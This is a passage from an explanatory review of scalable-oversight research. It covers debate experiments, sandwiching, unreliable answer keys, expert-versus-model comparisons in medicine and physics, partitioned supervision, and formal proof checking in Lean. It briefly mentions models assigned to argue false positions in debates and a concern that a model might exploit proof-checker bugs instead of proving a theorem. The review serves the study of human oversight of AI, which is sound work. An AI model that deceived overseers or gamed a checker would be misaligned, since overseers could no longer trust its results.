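| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
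| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, weighted vote | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate significantly improved people's accuracy. Of the 92 people in the main debate experiment, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 did the opposite. Consultancy didn't significantly improve accuracy, but it raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than after a debate.

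The people in the debate experiment began with scores below the 50% expected from guessing, mainly because of how the researchers had balanced the groups. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that computers capable of a billion billion calculations per second exist, or that nobody has built one yet. The researchers wanted similar numbers of people with the correct and the mistaken belief, so they randomly removed responses from the larger group where necessary. In the main debate experiment, 47 people had the correct belief and 45 the mistaken one.

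The false statement in each pair was written to fit the mistaken belief. Someone who thinks that no such computer exists will naturally reject the statement that a machine called Frontier became the first publicly acknowledged one in 2022. People with a mistaken general belief therefore chose the right statement only 20.0% of the time before the debate, and those with the correct belief chose it 61.7% of the time:

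(47 × 61.7 + 45 × 20.0) / 92 = 41.3%

After the debate, participants who had started with the correct belief scored 70.2%, and those who had started with the mistaken belief scored 44.4%. Most of the improvement came from the second group, who were still wrong more often than not. Balancing the groups is a good way to test whether debate can correct people as well as mislead them, but it also affects the size of the result. If 80% of participants had started with the correct belief and each group had scored the same, overall accuracy would have risen from 53% to 65%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16.

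A final accuracy of 57.6% is also only 1.5 standard errors above guessing. The advantage over consultancy is uncertain too, since final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate, or about 1.2 standard errors. The people in the consultancies also had less to correct, because their initial accuracy was 10 points higher. This was partly because those with mistaken beliefs happened to do much better on the opening question than their counterparts in the debates (37.5% against 20.0%).

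Voting gave the highest scores, but members' mistaken beliefs still lowered its accuracy. The weighted vote after the debate was right 86% of the time when most members had begun with the correct belief, and 44% of the time when most had begun with the mistaken one. In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate with one another for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

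### People compared with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models. These scores are for models that answered without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
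| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the steep decline of Gemma, a small model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's 6-point fall could be chance (p = 0.07). The paper's title contrasts people, who correct themselves through debate, with weaker models, which don't. But the models had much less to correct, because most of them already knew the answers and nobody had balanced them for mistaken beliefs.

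A fairer comparison comes from tests in which the researchers instructed each model to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief. The models then started at around 50%, as people did. Debate raised GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, but had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2. This comparison is still imperfect because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A model that stuck to a false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

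Carro and colleagues did not report how many questions Claude Opus 4.5 could answer alone. They inferred the capability gap from general benchmarks, the participants' lack of expertise, and people's low scores before the debate. Their results for other models allow a more direct estimate. GPT-4o, a much older model, chose the right statement 86.4% of the time without a debate, compared with 61.7% for people who held the correct general belief. If Opus 4.5 knows at least as much as GPT-4o, which seems very likely, it was at least about 25 points ahead of even these better-informed participants.

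That is a large gap in remembered facts, but people with internet access might have closed it. Anyone allowed to search could have checked within minutes whether Frontier was the first publicly acknowledged machine of its kind. Modulo's ten unaided researchers had matched GPT-4 on questions that were probably harder to look up.

By the same figures, someone who accepted GPT-4o's choice every time would have scored 86.4%, far above the 57.6% that people reached after a debate and the 65.3% of the weighted votes. These debates were therefore a poor way to get correct answers from a model that would give them directly. Debate could still be useful, because it is meant to protect people from a model that may be arguing for something false, as Opus 4.5 did in half of its assigned positions.

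A direct test would let Opus 4.5 choose its own answers and would count how many of its mistakes people caught with a critic's help. It would need many more than 100 questions, because a model that was right 95% of the time would make only five mistakes in 100. Some of those five could be errors in the answer key, since no specialist checked the researchers' statements.

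## When expert answers and answer keys stop being reliable

A sandwiching experiment needs someone who can grade the result. When a model is about as accurate as the experts or the answer key, a disagreement with them no longer shows whether the model is wrong.

Suppose a share f of the answers in a key is wrong and a model answers a share m of the questions correctly, with no link between the two. Ignoring the few questions that both get wrong, the share of the model's apparent mistakes that are really mistakes in the key is

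f × m / (f × m + (1 − f) × (1 − m))

If 5% of the key's answers are wrong and a model is right 70% of the time, 11% of the model's answers that are marked wrong are actually right. That share rises to 32% for a model that is right 90% of the time, and to 72% at 98%. It passes half once the model makes fewer mistakes than the key, and an overseer who accepts every answer will then lose more marks for right answers than for wrong ones.

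More able experts can settle the disputed cases, if such experts exist. In 2025 and 2026 that depended heavily on the subject.

### Experts looking for flaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban. Experts had confirmed that each solution was right or explained what was wrong with it. The researchers then asked five models from late 2024 and early 2025 whether each solution, or each sentence of it, was correct and, if not, what the flaw was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the five, compared the models' explanations with the experts'.

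The researchers could compare the models with additional experts on some of the material. These scores come from one expert per item, except in surgery, where three clinicians voted. The best model varies by column.

| Material | Right or flawed: expert | Best model | Naming the flaw: expert | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lojban | 92.3% | 83.7% | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| Python programs | 98.4% | 97.2% | not measured | not measured |
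| Arguments about programs | 92.2% | 89.7% | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Surgery | 91.1% | 91.2% | 84.6% | 81.9% |
| Law | 89.5% | 89.0% | 58.7% | 81.9% |
| Hard medical questions | 57.7% | 84.2% | 34.4% | 66.2% |

Experts clearly outperformed the models only on Lojban. The expert accepted 98.8% of the correct sentences, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted only 70.2%, though Claude caught more of the flawed ones (91.8% versus 86.7%). The expert also gave a matching explanation for every flaw they caught, whereas o3-mini, the best model at explaining, did so for about 79% of the flaws it caught.

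Lojban has few speakers, so the models had probably seen little of it in training. The comparison is also rough, because the expert judged only 20 arguments and the models judged all 192. The researchers used only sentences on which two earlier reviewers had agreed, which removed the cases experts were most likely to disagree on. One of those reviewers thought that 18 of the 48 Lojban questions had no correct option.

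Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose hard medical questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong according to the answer key. Two clinicians answered each question, taking a median of 29 minutes with internet access, and agreed with the key only a little more than half the time. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American doctors do things differently, and they left these 97 questions out of the comparison.

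Choosing questions that a model appears to get wrong also favors questions where the answer key is wrong. By the formula above, if 5% of the key is wrong and the model is right 90% of the time, the key is wrong on about a third of the questions the model appears to miss. The models' large lead over clinicians therefore doesn't prove that they were better at medicine. The questions came from a public collection, so the models may also have seen the official answers in training.

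### Business decisions

Experts had a much larger lead in *EuroExec*. Its 413 questions about European business decisions came from 47 professionals, who drew on cases they had worked on. Each question had a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should contain. Two experts graded each answer without knowing who had written it. An answer counted as a success if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality and included at least 60% of the checklist items.

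Claude Fable 5, the best of six models, succeeded on 56.9% of the questions. For 33 questions, the professional who wrote the question also wrote an answer, and these answers had a success rate of 92.4%.

That difference probably overstates the experts' lead, because they had written the checklists for the questions they answered. They met 94.9% of the checklist items and Fable 5 met 61.9%, but their scores for general quality were much closer, at 4.33 and 4.14. Each question or its checklist also had to be rewritten until a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the items. This took about 30 attempts on average and made the questions harder for models, though not necessarily for people.

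The blind rankings, which didn't require the graders to follow the checklist, are better evidence. The graders ranked the professional's answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time. If all seven answers had been equally good, the professional's would have come first about 14% of the time.

However, the graders often disagreed. The correlation between their rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.34, which means they put a given pair of answers in the same order about (1 + 0.34) / 2 = 67% of the time. Such disagreement averages out when researchers compare models over hundreds of questions. It is a bigger problem in a sandwiching experiment, where the expert has to decide whether the overseer was right about one answer.

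### Doctors marking doctors

Studies from 2026 conflict on whether doctors still write better medical replies than models. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on real online consultations in China, the original doctor's reply scored higher than any model's. The doctors led because they made fewer of the unsafe or unsuitable statements that lose marks, not because they covered more of the points a good reply should include. They did this even though doctors on such services are expected to reply within about 20 seconds.

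In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), doctors working on 149 primary-care cases scored 66.9 out of 100 for their choice of diagnostic tests and 61.2 for initial treatment, while Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 and 86.6. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) used doctors' replies as the gold standard for answering patients who had left hospital. Sixteen other doctors, who didn't know who had written each reply, rated this gold standard below every AI system for both accuracy and completeness. The difference in accuracy was small, and some individual AI replies were less accurate than the doctor's.

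Part of the conflict probably comes from the grading. A long, thorough reply scores well when graders reward completeness, but it also gives a model more chances to lose marks for bad advice. Graders have to use medical judgement to decide how much one harmful sentence should count against several useful ones.

Doctors don't agree very closely on such judgements. In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), graders decide whether a model's reply in a health conversation meets particular criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares a model grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B, with doctors on 29,511 of these decisions. The model's macro-F1 against individual doctors' verdicts was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for doctors against each other. By this standard the model could replace a doctor as a grader, but the standard is agreement with other doctors, so a doctor who noticed something that colleagues had missed would score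 lower.

Changing the grader can also affect a score as much as changing the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher on HealthBench when Gemma graded it than in OpenAI's own results, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest conversations. A fair comparison between generations of models, or between models and doctors, therefore requires the same grader throughout.

Doctors can still contribute knowledge that a general model lacks. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by editing a model's draft. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted them to local practice and patients' expectations. But the doctors sometimes trusted the drafts too much. Telling the model what to change was easier than editing the text directly, but it introduced errors.

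### Physicists correcting their own solutions

In physics, a model has exposed errors in solutions by leading specialists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in different areas. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring areas considerably longer. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess. One problem is to calculate a quantity for a four-dimensional black hole that physicists had already calculated for a five-dimensional one. The solver has to find the earlier paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them.

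GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and no human hints, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Astra at first appeared to have made several more mistakes, but when the researchers consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case.

If "several" means at least three, the experts' original solutions were right on at most 47 of the 50 problems, fewer than Astra got right. This is a demanding comparison for the model because each expert had chosen a problem from their own area.

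Astra failed only one problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The human author had started with the equation and generated the curve, while the model had to work backwards from slightly imprecise data. Like the readers who had seen the QuALITY stories, the author had information that the other side lacked. No other model solved the problem either.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem in established tests. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere examined answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong, and sorted the causes into mistakes by the model, faulty questions or answer keys, and faulty grading. On three tests drawn from public sources, the model had made a mistake in only 4 of 152 cases. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P / (3√6) because the answer key had √6 P / 18,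 although the two expressions are equal.

The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on three expert-written tests before and after the physicists corrected the marking and repaired or removed faulty questions.

| Test | Questions before | Score before | Questions after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics in Humanity's Last Exam | 202 | 47.3% | 116 | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 61.0% | 49 | 87.2% |
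| CritPt | 70 | 32.3% | 54 | 87.5% |

The two scores in each row cover partly different questions, so the improvement doesn't measure exactly how many marks the model had unfairly lost. For Humanity's Last Exam and the public tests, the physicists examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. This kind of audit finds errors that lowered the model's score but misses questions where the model's answer matched a wrong key. Chandra and colleagues likewise rechecked the experts' solutions where Astra's answers differed. Because the answers are numerical, an expert and a model are very unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance, but both could use the same wrong formula. Some of the experts had used AI to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

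In both projects, the written answers became unreliable before the physicists did. Someone who had made a mistake in a long calculation could usually recognise it after seeing that a model's answer differed. This helps oversight, but it depends on finding the right specialist. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and there may be no single person who can mark a question that spans several specialties.

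### Specialists who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to estimate a model's accuracy from many partial judgements when nobody knows the full answer. A cardiologist, for example, may be unable to diagnose a patient but quite sure that the problem isn't the heart.

The method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option falls in a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the option in their field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the correct answer, and if not, they know one wrong answer and can check whether the model chose it.

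Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and specialists have ruled out one of them in each of 300 cases. The model chose the ruled-out diagnosis in 30 cases, or 10%. Each case has three wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of them, so a wrong answer from the model will be the ruled-out one a third of the time. The model must therefore be wrong about three times as often as it is caught, or 30% of the time. In general, if there are K options and the model avoids the ruled-out one in a share q of cases,

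accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

which here gives 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 70%.

The estimate is correct on average but less precise than one from full answers. With accuracy A and n cases, its standard error is

√((A + K − 2) × (1 − A) / n) = √(2.7 × 0.3 / 300) = 0.052

or 5.2 points, compared with 2.6 points for 300 complete answers. Matching that precision would take 1 + 2 / 0.7 = 3.9 times as many cases, or about 1,160. The researchers can recover some precision by also using the cases in which a specialist said yes.

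Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing question sets with known answers. On GPQA, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano scored 59.5% against the full answer key, and three estimates, each based on 120 ruled-out options, averaged 59.2%. The close match was partly luck, because a single estimate from 120 options had a standard error of about 9 points. The method did worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, where it estimated the model's accuracy at 10.8%, compared with 19.4% using the complete answers.

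The researchers in these tests generated the specialists' verdicts from the answer keys instead of asking real specialists, so every verdict was as reliable as the key. Real specialists would make mistakes, and these matter more as models improve. If, in the four-diagnosis example, a specialist wrongly says no in 10% of the cases that belong to their field, about 3.2% of ruled-out diagnoses will be correct. A model that is right 70% of the time will then appear to be right 64% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right only 86% of the time. The specialists' mistakes would account for most of the second model's apparent errors, just as they do with a faulty answer key.

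The method also gives an accuracy only for a whole set of questions and can't confirm an individual answer, so a patient would still need someone who can make the correct diagnosis. The overall accuracy is enough to choose between two models or to compare oversight methods. Yin and colleagues also used it to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining calls to a model, and the resulting systems outperformed several designed by hand.

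### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check a proof without relying on an expert to read it. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer normally checks every step of a formal proof, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

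Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis went through four checks. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people then confirmed that the whole program compiled without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several independently written programs checked the logic of the proof, and one of them, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

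Only the first check needed people who understood number theory, and they did that work before the proof appeared. Anyone with a suitable computer could repeat the other three without following any of the argument. In this case, even a very large gap in ability between the model and its overseer does no harm, because the overseer doesn't have to judge the reasoning.

People can still misjudge whether a proof establishes the claim they care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45% of them came with Lean code. It also reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with such code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every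 main result, but readers could easily assume that a paper's Lean code proved its main theorem.

Proof-checking programs can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in these bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen a model do this without being asked. He responded by writing a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann hypothesis.

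This kind of marking works only if people can state in a formal language exactly what counts as success, and the solution can be written as a proof. Much of mathematics qualifies, as do some questions about software, such as whether a program sorts every possible list correctly. Ordinary tests can check that only for the lists somebody thought to try. Judging whether a patch is readable enough for a project's maintainers doesn't qualify, and neither does making a diagnosis or a business decision. In physics, a computer can confirm that an answer follows from a set of equations but not that those equations describe the real system.

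Even when the rules are exact, an answer key can be wrong if nobody checks the program that applies them. *RuleArena*, a test that includes tax calculations, uses a program to produce its reference answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) shows that the program left out an instruction to replace negative amounts on one line with zero. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of 300 reference answers, or 9%. Because the program applied the wrong rule consistently, rerunning it would not have revealed the error.

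Cotra excluded most tasks that suit machine checking from sandwiching, but these tasks could still provide an expert reference that remains reliable when models surpass every mathematician. Researchers could show overseers a model's argument in ordinary language, withhold the result of the formal check, and test whether the overseers correctly accept or reject the theorem. To judge the argument itself, researchers would also need a formal version that followed the same steps, since a true theorem can have a faulty proof.
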